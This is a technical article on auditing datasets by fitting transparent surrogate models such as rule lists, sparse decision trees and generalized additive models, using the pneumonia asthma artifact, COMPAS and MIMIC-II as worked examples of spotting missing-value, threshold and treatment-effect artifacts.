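# Using transparent surrogate models to audit what a dataset will teach opaque models

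## What the audit is, and the pneumonia study behind it

Auditing a dataset with a transparent surrogate means taking data intended for a model that people cannot read, fitting a readable model to it, and checking the readable model for patterns nobody wants learned. The readable model may be a list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a sum of curves with one curve per input. The unreadable one is typically a neural network or a combination of hundreds of trees, with too many interacting numbers for anyone to follow. High accuracy on test data does not show that such a model is safe to use, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same misleading patterns. A readable model can expose those patterns, but determining whether the unreadable model also learned them is a separate and harder problem.

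The reasoning behind the audit goes back to a 1990s medical project, in which a team rejected its most accurate model because of something they found in a different model.

### The pneumonia project

In the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, physicians and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an average cost for hospital care 18 to 28 times that of home care. The team hoped that a model that predicted each patient's risk of dying would help doctors decide whom to admit.

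*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The models included a neural network, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) and a program that learned rules. Each record held 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, chest X-ray findings and a yes-or-no entry for asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

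*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the rule learner worked. A first program searched the training data for if-then rules, such as one predicting low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above 47.5. A second program ranked these rules, giving extra weight at each step to patients misclassified by the rules already chosen, and kept the set with the lowest total penalty for errors. The team could set the penalty for calling a dying patient low-risk up to 80 times as high as the penalty for calling a survivor high-risk. Where rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side. In the 1997 comparison, the first program produced 738 rules, and the final sets contained between 90 and 427. These sets were too large to hold in mind, but a reader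 could still pick out a single rule and ask a doctor about it.

One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team raised the rule with the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real because they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. On this account, the treatment worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

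This explanation was the doctors' informed judgement, and the published accounts don't support it with an analysis of treatment records. Admission decisions may also have contributed. The records covered only patients admitted to hospital, so if doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent similar patients without asthma home, the asthmatics in the data would have been less ill to begin with. Both explanations attribute the low death rate to how doctors handled asthma, not to any protective effect of asthma itself.

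### From the rules to the network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team then decided against using its neural networks on patients. If the rule-based system had learned that asthma lowers risk, they write, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too." A hospital relying on such a network might send asthmatics home, withdrawing the care that had kept them alive.

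That inference appears to assume that a more accurate model will learn every pattern that a less accurate model learned from the same records. The assumption is plausible here, because the network received asthma as an input, and Caruana and colleagues report that the logistic regression had learned the same pattern, so it appeared with two quite different methods. But the network could also have learned part of the effect through related inputs, such as wheezing or the number of other diseases, or applied it to only some asthmatics.

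None of these accounts reports a check of the network itself. In the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues remark that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, and they compare the models by their errors. The main text of the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues analyses a later network's predictions in detail, including the money it might save, but does not examine how that network treated asthma. Caruana's wording also became less certain over time. The "certainly" of 2015 became "pretty sure" in February 2017, and the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (August 2017) say that the network "probably did, too." A basic check could have been done without access to the network's insides, by running it twice on each test patient, once with asthma marked and once without, and comparing the predicted risks.

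The team had another reason for its decision, which applies even if the network never learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues say the asthma problem alone was fixable, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but the team worried about other problems it might not have noticed. In their example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive unusually aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Nobody could read through the network to rule that out. The team went ahead with logistic regression, where it could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

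This caution meant giving up some accuracy, which is usually measured here by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Caruana and colleagues cite a wide gap on one of the project's two datasets, 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. The fuller results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 suggest a smaller loss. Logistic regression had reached 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, which the team thought its method of selecting variables might explain. The rule learner scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, Cooper and colleagues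 had found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

### The return to the data

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input so that each input's effect can be drawn as a graph. For a patient with inputs x₁ to xₙ and a predicted probability of death p, the model is

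log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each f is a shape function, the curve that the model learns for one input. The curve raises the predicted risk where it is above zero and lowers it where it is below. One extra point on the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees. In a second version, they added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. These terms can be drawn as heat maps.

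They kept the original split between training and test patients. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.843, the GAM 0.854 and the GAM with pairwise terms 0.857. Random forests and boosted trees, two opaque methods built from many decision trees, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, since the best model correctly ordered only 14 more pairs of patients per thousand than the worst. On these records, a model that people could read matched or slightly beat the opaque tree-based methods.

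The asthma pattern appeared again, as a term that lowered the risk score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also each lowered the predicted risk of death, two patterns that the project had missed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. (Caruana's 2017 account lists heart disease instead of chronic lung disease.) According to Caruana, the original rule learner had produced no rules about these two patterns, so a team that read all its rules would still have found only the asthma problem. Caruana believes that the old network had learned these patterns too, but this was not tested, and neither was the original inference about asthma.

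The chest pain result also shows how little a curve reveals about its cause. The variable list that Cooper and colleagues printed in 1997 includes pleuritic chest pain (pain that sharpens with breathing), which seems to be the same input. If so, it was probably a symptom of the current illness and not a long-standing condition, and the explanation that patients were already under medical care fits it less well. An auditor would want to settle which it was before choosing a repair.

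Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, again analysed pneumonia records from the same hospital database and estimated the size of the three effects. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of about 11%, 20% lower odds mean a risk of about 9%. That difference is modest for any one patient, but it could change the decision to home treatment in a borderline case.

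They also report that these estimates do not depend on the class of model or the fitting algorithm. This is the best support so far for the guess made in the 1990s, since a network would probably recover a pattern that many kinds of model recover. The support is still indirect, because the analysis concerns models fitted decades after the network that the team shelved. It also draws on the same source of records, so it does not show that the effects hold in other hospitals.

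### True of the data, wrong for admissions

The asthma rule described the records accurately, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission. The models estimated how likely a patient with given findings was to die with the treatment hospitals then gave such patients, while a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. Both risks are low for a healthy 20-year-old, but for someone with asthma, the risk with usual treatment may be low because doctors consider the risk of sending the patient home high.

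Lengerich and colleagues call a patient's risk under treatment effective risk, and the risk before any treatment acts on it underlying risk. Records of treated patients reflect only effective risk. A larger dataset from the same hospitals would make the estimate of effective risk more precise, but the quantity needed is underlying risk.

Ambrosino and colleagues, who were part of the project, had already warned that any model learned from these inpatient records relies on the assumption that patients with very low mortality in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and explained that they could not get better data because it would be unethical to assign severely ill patients to home treatment at random. Neither paper connects the assumption with asthma, though asthma is a clear case in which it fails.

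A second dataset, which also included people treated at home, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The network in the 2005 study recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Doctors had hospitalised 132 of those 394, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The estimated national saving of about $1.5 billion a year depended on assuming that their outcomes would have been the same at home.

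Caruana gives the example of an insurance company for which the asthma pattern is useful, because it forecasts deaths to set prices and reserves. The insurer needs effective risk, meaning the risk of death given the care patients actually receive, and a model that left out the lower death rate among asthmatics would forecast less accurately. The pattern also stays reliable, because forecasting deaths does not change how hospitals treat anyone. If a hospital used the same model for admissions, it would begin sending asthmatics home, and the low death rate behind the prediction would disappear. An auditor therefore has to know the model's intended use to judge whether the asthma term is hazardous.

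### Terms

An *artifact* is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but that nobody should rely on for the intended use. The link between asthma and survival is an artifact when a model is used for hospital admissions, but an ordinary predictor when the insurer uses it.

A *transparent model* is one whose whole rule people can read and check. Short rule lists, small trees, GAMs and logistic regressions with few inputs qualify, while a set of 427 rules is a borderline case. An *opaque model* is one whose learned rule people cannot read directly. Even a small model can be opaque, such as the network in the 1997 comparison, which had only about 600 weights.

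A *shortcut* is an artifact that a trained model uses. The project's logistic regression had one, as its negative weight for asthma shows, and it is reasonable to suspect that the neural network had it too. *Transfer* means that the opaque model has learned the pattern found in the transparent one. Caruana and colleagues inferred transfer but did not test for it.

A transparent model can be fitted in two ways. A *data surrogate* is fitted to the dataset's own labels, here the recorded deaths and survivals, and shows what there is to learn from the data. The rule learner and the 2015 GAM were both data surrogates, although they were also built to make predictions. A *model surrogate* is fitted to an opaque model's predictions and shows what that model learned.

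An experiment on the pneumonia data shows the difference. For *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained new neural networks on the records and then fitted additive models to the networks' outputs. Some networks received inputs that medical experts had cut into ranges, so every breathing rate within a range became the same input. The additive models received the original numbers, but their curves still showed steps where the experts had made their cuts. Those steps came from the network, and an additive model fitted to the deaths themselves would not be expected to reproduce them. The same procedure could show how a network treats asthma, but the paper's main text presents curves only for blood oxygen and breathing rate.

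### The steps of the audit

1. Choose the inputs and the kind of transparent model.
2. Fit the model to the dataset's labels and read it with someone who knows the subject.
3. Decide which of its patterns are artifacts for the intended use.
4. Judge how likely the opaque model is to learn each artifact.
5. Test the opaque model for the artifacts that matter.
6. Repair the data or replace the opaque model, then test again.

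## Choosing the inputs and the transparent model

### The inputs

A transparent model can show a pattern only if at least one of its inputs reflects that pattern. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because every record had an entry for asthma. Without that entry, the lower death rate among asthmatics would have shown up faintly, if at all, in related inputs such as wheezing, where a doctor would have had less reason to object. The auditor should therefore give the transparent model more inputs than the opaque model will receive.

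Useful additions include fields that record where the data came from, such as the hospital, the date and the person who assigned the label. Suppose one hospital in a collection of chest X-rays treats much sicker patients than the others. A network trained on the images isn't given the hospital's name, but it may recognise the hospital from marks left by its scanner and predict a higher risk for everyone X-rayed there. A transparent model with the hospital among its inputs shows how far the labels differ between hospitals after allowing for the other inputs, and so how much a network could gain by recognising them. Similarly, a date field can reveal a change in labelling rules, and an annotator field can reveal that one person marks far more comments as abusive than colleagues do. Fitting the model again without the field is also useful, because an input whose effect grows is probably standing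 in for the missing field, and the opaque model could use that input in the same way.

Missing values need their own inputs. In the pneumonia records, a zero for blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model gave these patients a lower risk, which suggests that doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked healthy. The pattern was easy to see because zero lies outside the plausible range. Filling the gaps with an ordinary value would have hidden this signal in the middle of the curve. A missingness flag, a yes-or-no input for whether anyone took the measurement, separates missing values from measured ones.

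Sensitive fields such as race and sex should stay in the audit even if the final model will not receive them. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) removed race from a model of reoffending trained on the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model's overall loss, a measure of error that counts confident mistakes most heavily, rose by only 0.1%, so the other five inputs could supply nearly everything that race had contributed to the predictions. An auditor who saw only the model without race would find no race term, although the model's predictions might still differ by race almost as much as before.

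The form of the inputs also matters. Medical experts on the pneumonia project had cut age into ten ranges, including 64 to 68 and 84 to 88. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the experts' ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The model fitted to exact ages had small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Each jump falls within one of the experts' ranges, so the coarser model could not have shown it, whether it was real or not.

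Text does not come in columns, so an auditor has to build the inputs. These could be word counts, for example, or nameable features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's internal activity.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a general recipe for fitting a transparent model. The algorithm searches a readable class of models for the one with the lowest value of

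average loss + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a simpler model. The main classes differ in what they penalise and how they search.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits an example decides the prediction. CORELS, the algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) present in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looks for the list that minimises

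(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second keeps the list short, which also limits overfitting (*Learning Fair Rule Lists*, 2019). On the Broward County data, CORELS found a three-rule list that predicts reoffending within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no reoffending. Lists of this kind were about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS tool.

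CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions that hold for enough examples, and builds lists by adding one rule at a time. Later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because the first matching rule decides. The mistakes already made, plus λ for each rule used, therefore set a minimum score for every list that begins the same way. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.34, λ is 0.01, and a two-rule opening already misclassifies 33% of the examples. Any list with that opening scores at least 0.35, so the algorithm discards them all without building them. This method, called branch and bound, ends when it has scored or ruled out every list, which proves that no list built from the same conditions scores lower than the best one found. Angelino and colleagues usually found the best list within seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes, on datasets with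 thousands of examples and hundreds of candidate rules. The inputs must all be yes-or-no, so someone has to divide continuous measurements into ranges first.

Decision trees pose a harder search problem. The usual programs pick the best first split, then the best split on each side, and never reconsider, so nobody knows how far the result falls short of the best possible tree. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, which minimises the loss plus a penalty λ for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. GOSDT scores a partly built tree as if every unfinished branch will predict perfectly. If that score is still worse than the score of the best tree found so far, it drops the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also identifies each subproblem by the examples it contains. Splitting on age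 and then sex can produce the same group of people as splitting on sex and then age, and the program solves that group only once.

For a continuous input, GOSDT can consider a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values. Some earlier programs saved time by banning thresholds between neighbouring examples with the same label. Lin and colleagues built a small dataset on which this restriction lowers the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead saves time by using guesses from a boosted-tree model to guide the search, so the choice of that model may affect which patterns the tree can show.

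Rule lists and trees show combinations of conditions well because a single rule can join three or four. Their objectives also create two blind spots, one of which comes from the penalty λ on each rule or leaf. In an optimal list or tree with λ at 0.01, every additional rule or leaf has to remove errors on at least 1% of the training data, or about 62 people in the COMPAS dataset. The dataset contains only 31 Asian defendants, so the model could never include a rule for a pattern that affected only them.

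Scoring models on plain accuracy creates the other blind spot. A typical pneumonia patient was likely to survive with or without asthma, so a model scored this way predicts survival in both cases. A split on asthma would correct few errors, if any, so the sparsity penalty would remove it. The project's own rule learner avoided this problem by heavily penalizing missed deaths. GOSDT can also optimize weighted error, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), or AUC. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which the best tree for plain accuracy has no splits, while the best tree for balanced accuracy has six leaves. When the outcome is rare, an auditor who keeps the default setting may get a model with no splits and wrongly conclude that the dataset is clean.

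### Logistic regression and additive models

Logistic regression is quick to fit and works with thousands of inputs, and the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the prediction. But it can only model each effect as a straight line. If risk is high at both ends of the blood pressure range and low in the middle, the fitted line may be almost flat.

A GAM allows curves instead. The formula for the pneumonia model is one case of a general form, which also has room for pairwise terms:

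g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant b corresponds to β₀ in the pneumonia formula. The link function g converts the expected outcome, E[y], to a scale on which effects add up. That scale is the log odds for a yes-or-no outcome and the original scale for a quantity such as price. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve to average zero over the training data, so an auditor can delete a curve without changing the model's average score.

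The method of Caruana and colleagues adds pairwise terms last. It first fits the best model without them, then ranks every possible pair of inputs by how well it explains the remaining errors, and uses cross-validation to decide how many of the top pairs to keep. In the pneumonia model, one pairwise term combined age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer could not have shown that reversal. Pairwise terms cannot capture an effect that needs three inputs at once, and a tree is better for finding one.

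An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of many small trees. The fitting goes round the inputs in turn:

1. Start with every curve flat at zero, so that the model predicts the average risk for everyone.
2. Calculate each training example's residual, the part of the outcome that the model does not yet explain.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals using only the first input, and add a small fraction of its output to that input's curve.
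4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same with the second input, then the third, until every input has had a turn.
5. Go round again, often thousands of times, and stop when predictions on held-out examples no longer improve.

Each tree uses one input, so adding up an input's trees gives a curve made of steps. Chang and colleagues set the fraction in step 3 to 1% and stopped fitting after 50 trees without improvement.

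Taking turns matters most when two inputs carry nearly the same information. An algorithm that always picks the most useful input will choose the slightly stronger one repeatedly until nothing is left for the other to explain. The EBM adjusts each input's curve slightly in every round, so both curves end up showing an effect. An auditor wants to see both effects if one input is race and the other is postcode.

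The EBM also repeats the procedure on many random resamples of the data, which is called bagging. The final curve is the average, and the error bars show how much the curve varied across resamples. Caruana and colleagues used 100 resamples and drew bars one standard deviation above and below the curve. They avoided the narrower standard error because bagging is known to understate how much complex models vary. Wide bars are a good reason to distrust a bump, but narrow bars mean only that the same algorithm found it repeatedly in similar data. A different algorithm might draw the curve differently.

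### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang and colleagues measured how much that choice of algorithm matters. They fitted nine kinds of additive model to ten datasets, including the pneumonia records, and repeated each fit on five random splits of the data. The best kinds were almost equally accurate. The average AUC was 0.866 for the EBM, 0.865 for splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end, and 0.864 for FLAM, which penalises changes in the curve and so tends to produce long flat stretches. A boosted-tree model free to combine inputs also scored 0.866, so the best additive models were readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

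Yet the models showed different patterns in COMPAS. To isolate the effect of sparsity, Chang and colleagues altered the EBM so that it always grew its next tree on the most useful input instead of cycling through the inputs. On COMPAS this sparse version had an AUC of 0.745, against 0.743 for both the standard EBM and the splines, and these differences are much smaller than the variation between random splits. The sparse version showed almost no effect of race, while the splines showed a strong one and the standard EBM showed clear effects of both race and sex. For the length of a defendant's stay in custody, FLAM's curve was flat, while the splines' curve rose steeply.

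An auditor who had fitted only the sparse model would have reported that race played no part in the data. Chang and colleagues think that model attributed the effect of race to stronger inputs correlated with it. The tiny loss from removing race is consistent with that explanation, but also with a race effect that was small to begin with. They acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes. The model that spreads credit across more inputs is still the safer choice for an audit, because a visible race term gives people something to investigate.

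They also found that sparsity can reduce accuracy for small groups, but the evidence is mixed. On COMPAS, the sparse EBM's loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. Removing race from the standard EBM raised the loss for Asian defendants by a similar 6.1%, but in a group this small, a few cases could account for either figure. For the 11 Native American defendants, the sparse version's loss was 2.3% lower. The Adult dataset, which uses American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, has larger groups. There the sparse version's loss was 5% higher for white people, 7% higher for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo, and 19% higher for the 271 recorded as "other". Removing sex from the standard EBM raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The Adult results are more convincing, although the sparse version's loss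 rose by close to the overall 5% for most groups.

The models also disagreed about sharp local patterns. MIMIC-II is a dataset of 24,508 intensive-care patients, about 12% of whom died. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332, which Chang and colleagues traced to missing data. Staff often did not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332, so a group of low-risk patients all had that value. FLAM's curve showed the drop too. The splines could not bend sharply enough and spread it across the range from 300 to 600, which made patients in that range look safer than they were. Their AUC was only 0.006 lower than the EBM's, so this error would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

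Only the tree-based models showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively once their blood pressure crosses these round numbers. Chang and colleagues also replaced the real labels with labels generated by a known model, so that they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. When the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models' curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. A step in an EBM's curve can therefore come from the algorithm, which makes the dips at 175 and 225 weaker evidence of doctors' habits.

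On six such datasets, Chang and colleagues scored how well each method recovered the true curves in its worst case, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, an additive model built with the XGBoost package 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. The EBM came first only when they combined this score with accuracy, use of many inputs and the other properties they measured, and XGBoost was close behind. Caruana, one of Chang's co-authors, helped develop the methods behind the EBM. The results support starting with an EBM, but they equally support fitting a second kind of additive model before believing any one curve.

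### Whether a finding holds in every good model

Comparing two or three algorithms samples only a few of the models that fit the data well. The Rashomon set contains all such models within one model class. For sparse trees, Xin and colleagues define it as every tree whose score, meaning its error plus a penalty for its number of leaves, is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. If ε is 0.05, the set includes every tree that scores within 5% of the best. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models can explain the same data about equally well.

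TreeFARMS was the first program to list the whole set for sparse trees. It works like GOSDT, except that it discards a half-built tree only when the tree can no longer get within the (1 + ε) limit. On COMPAS, with λ at 0.005 and ε at 0.15, the set contained about a trillion trees. Resampling the data and refitting finds very few of the trees in the set. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. Other methods given resampled data found around 20,000 distinct trees, and most of their trees were not good enough to belong to the set.

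With the full set of good trees available, an auditor can measure how much each one relies on a suspect input and take the lowest and highest values. If even the lowest is large, every good tree relies heavily on the input, and if even the highest is small, none makes much use of it. A wide range means that good models exist both with and without the pattern, so chance determined whether the first fitted tree used it. In a survey about accepting coupons for bars, Xin and colleagues found that every good tree relied on how often people went to bars. On COMPAS, inputs for prior offences were very important to some good trees.

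This test can mislead when two inputs are nearly copies of each other. If half of the good trees use postcode and the other half use race, the lowest reliance on each is zero, even though every good tree uses one of them. Counting the trees that use at least one of the related inputs solves this. The direction of an input's effect needs a separate count, because an input can matter in every tree but raise the prediction in some and lower it in others.

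The set can also show what would happen if some of the data were bad. Xin and colleagues prove that if K of the n training examples are removed, the best tree for the remaining data is already in the original set, as long as

ε ≥ 2K / (n × best score)

If an auditor distrusts 1% of the records and the best score is 0.30, an ε of 0.067 is enough. The auditor can rescore the listed trees on the cleaned data, without a new search, to see whether the best one still uses the suspect input.

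Additive models have continuous weights, so nobody can list their Rashomon set one model at a time. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe its shape instead. Their model cuts each input into bins and gives each bin a weight, with a penalty for every step in a curve. Once the bins are fixed, the loss rises smoothly in every direction from the best set of weights, rather like the sides of a bowl. The good models therefore fill a region close to an ellipsoid:

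(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of weights, ω_c is the centre of the region, and Q sets its width in each direction. The region is wide where changing a weight hardly affects the loss. An auditor can draw thousands of good models from it, or search it for a model with a particular property. On a diabetes dataset, the central model had an odd jump in its blood pressure curve. Zhong and colleagues took 0.04 seconds to find an equally good model whose curve fell steadily, so the jump was not needed to fit the data well.

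They also examined the PF ratio in MIMIC-II, where their central model had the same kind of dip at around 330. Of 10,000 good models drawn from the region, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. The bin held only 0.012% of the data, about three patients, so its weight could change a lot with little effect on the loss.

That is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation. If the average had replaced many missing values, far more than three patients should have had a PF ratio of 332. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, or the bin may be a narrow one that sits next to the filled-in value but doesn't contain it. Neither paper settles this, but an auditor with access to the records could do so by counting how many patients have exactly the average value and adding a missingness flag. If the dip disappears when the flag is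 added, the filled-in values caused it.

### Faster enumeration since 2025

TreeFARMS is too slow or uses too much memory for many real datasets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and keep the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which gives up the guarantee of finding every tree. It uses a fast approximate method to estimate how well a branch could turn out, and drops the branch if the estimate is over the limit. On every dataset where the full set was known, PRAXIS found more than 98% of it on average. On COMPAS, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 for SORTeD and 65 for TreeFARMS. On a dataset of customers who cancel subscriptions, it took 35 seconds, compared with about 34 hours for SORTeD.

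All three programs need yes-or-no inputs, and users often turn a measurement into a handful of thresholds to keep the search manageable. A tree limited to three thresholds for the PF ratio would be unlikely to isolate the value 332, which needs one threshold just below it and another just above. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *ArborEnum*, the first exact method that uses the order of continuous values. If one threshold gives a score far over the limit, and moving it slightly would reassign only a few examples, then the neighbouring thresholds must fail too, so the program can skip them. They found that coarse thresholds missed many good trees and some important inputs. On some datasets, new inputs were still appearing late in the search. The exact search took nearly 40 hours on the Adult dataset, while an approximate version took about five minutes. Over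 20 datasets and three penalty settings, the approximate version found at least 94% of the trees on average.

A faster search can still miss patterns in small groups, because every leaf in a tree from the Rashomon set must correct a share of the data of at least λ − ε × (best score). Both teams reported timings with λ at 0.02 and ε at 0.03, so if the best score is 0.35, each leaf must correct about 1% of the examples. Finding that no good tree uses an input then rules out only common patterns, and an auditor looking for a rare one needs a smaller λ and a longer search.

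### Matching the model to the suspected flaw

Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for fairly clean tables with complicated combinations of categories, and GAMs for continuous measurements whose effects involve at most two inputs at a time. In an audit, the choice of model should depend as much on the kind of flaw as on the kind of data.

| Suspected flaw | Model to fit | Precaution |
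|---|---|---|
| One field, or a short combination, nearly gives away the label | Rule list or sparse tree | Use weighted errors, balanced accuracy or AUC if the outcome is rare |
| Missing values filled with one number | EBM with a missingness flag | Count the examples at that exact value; splines may smear the drop |
| Behaviour that changes at a threshold, such as a treatment cut-off | EBM on the original numbers | Fit a second kind of GAM, since tree-based curves can contain false steps |
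| An effect of race, sex or hospital hidden in related inputs | EBM that takes turns over all inputs | Fit with and without the field and compare the other curves |
| A pattern confined to a small group | EBM with the group as an input | Check the group's size and error bars; sparse models may drop the pattern |
| An effect that depends on two inputs together | GAM with pairwise terms | Check that the selection step kept the pair |
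| An effect that depends on three or more inputs | Sparse tree | Allow enough depth and a small enough penalty |
| A steady trend in the wrong direction, or many simple cues such as single words | Logistic regression | Avoid a strong sparsity penalty, which may keep only one of several related cues |
| A finding that may be an accident of one fit | Rashomon set of trees or GAMs | Count related inputs together and record the direction of the effect |

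## Reading the fitted model for flaws in tabular data

The auditor reads the fitted model one input at a time, looking for curves whose shapes the subject matter does not explain, and then searches the records for the cause. Medical data make good examples because doctors know roughly what shape many of the curves should have.

### How to read a curve

The height of a shape function at a given input value is the amount that value adds to the log odds. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, enough to raise a 10% risk of death to about 14%.

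Every curve should have a histogram of the data beneath it, because the curve continues even where the model has no examples. Readers should also check any heat maps that involve the same input, because in a model with pairwise terms, part of an input's effect can appear either in its own curve or in a heat map. Caruana warned in 2017 that forcing a curve to be smooth can push its detail into the heat maps.

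The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to read. Caruana and colleagues built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For large models, they suggest sorting the terms by a mixture of measures, including the drop in AUC when a term is removed and the largest amount the term adds or subtracts for any patient. An auditor should give weight to the second measure, since a flaw that affects only a few people barely changes the AUC.

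| Flaw | What it looks like in the model | What to check in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values entered as 0, −1 or 99 | A sudden change at one value, often with a gap beside it | Count the records at that value and ask the data's owners what it means |
| Missing values filled with the average | A narrow spike or dip at the mean or median | Count the records at exactly that value |
| Missing values filled in by a predictive model | Many small spikes, or a curve that is wrong over a wide range | Draw separate curves for measured and filled-in values |
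| A treatment or policy threshold | A jump, often at a round number | Plot how often people received the treatment at each value |
| Effective treatment of the sickest patients | Risk that peaks and then falls | Plot treatment in the same way, and compare other years |
| Duplicate records | Error bars that are too narrow, or a test score that is too good | Search for identical rows, including rows shared by the training and test sets |
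| Wrong labels | Curves that flatten out early, or a step in the field for source or date | Have someone label a sample again |
| Leakage from after the outcome | One curve far taller than the rest, and very high accuracy | Find out when each value entered the record |

### Missing values

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that an EBM trained on pneumonia records added 0.22 to the risk score for heart rates between 38 and 125. This range includes most healthy adults, and the risk score should be lowest there. No patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients the entry was zero, apparently because staff had not measured the rate or had considered it normal. The model had interpolated between the high risks at very low and very high heart rates. Patients with a zero received a score of −0.04, so entering a true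 rate of 80 instead of zero would raise a patient's predicted odds of death by about 30%.

Test data from the same hospitals could not reveal this error, because they would also lack normal heart rates. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees and neural networks to make similar predictions, since most models fill a gap by interpolating between the data on either side. They think Bayesian models that start from a strong assumption of low risk might be an exception.

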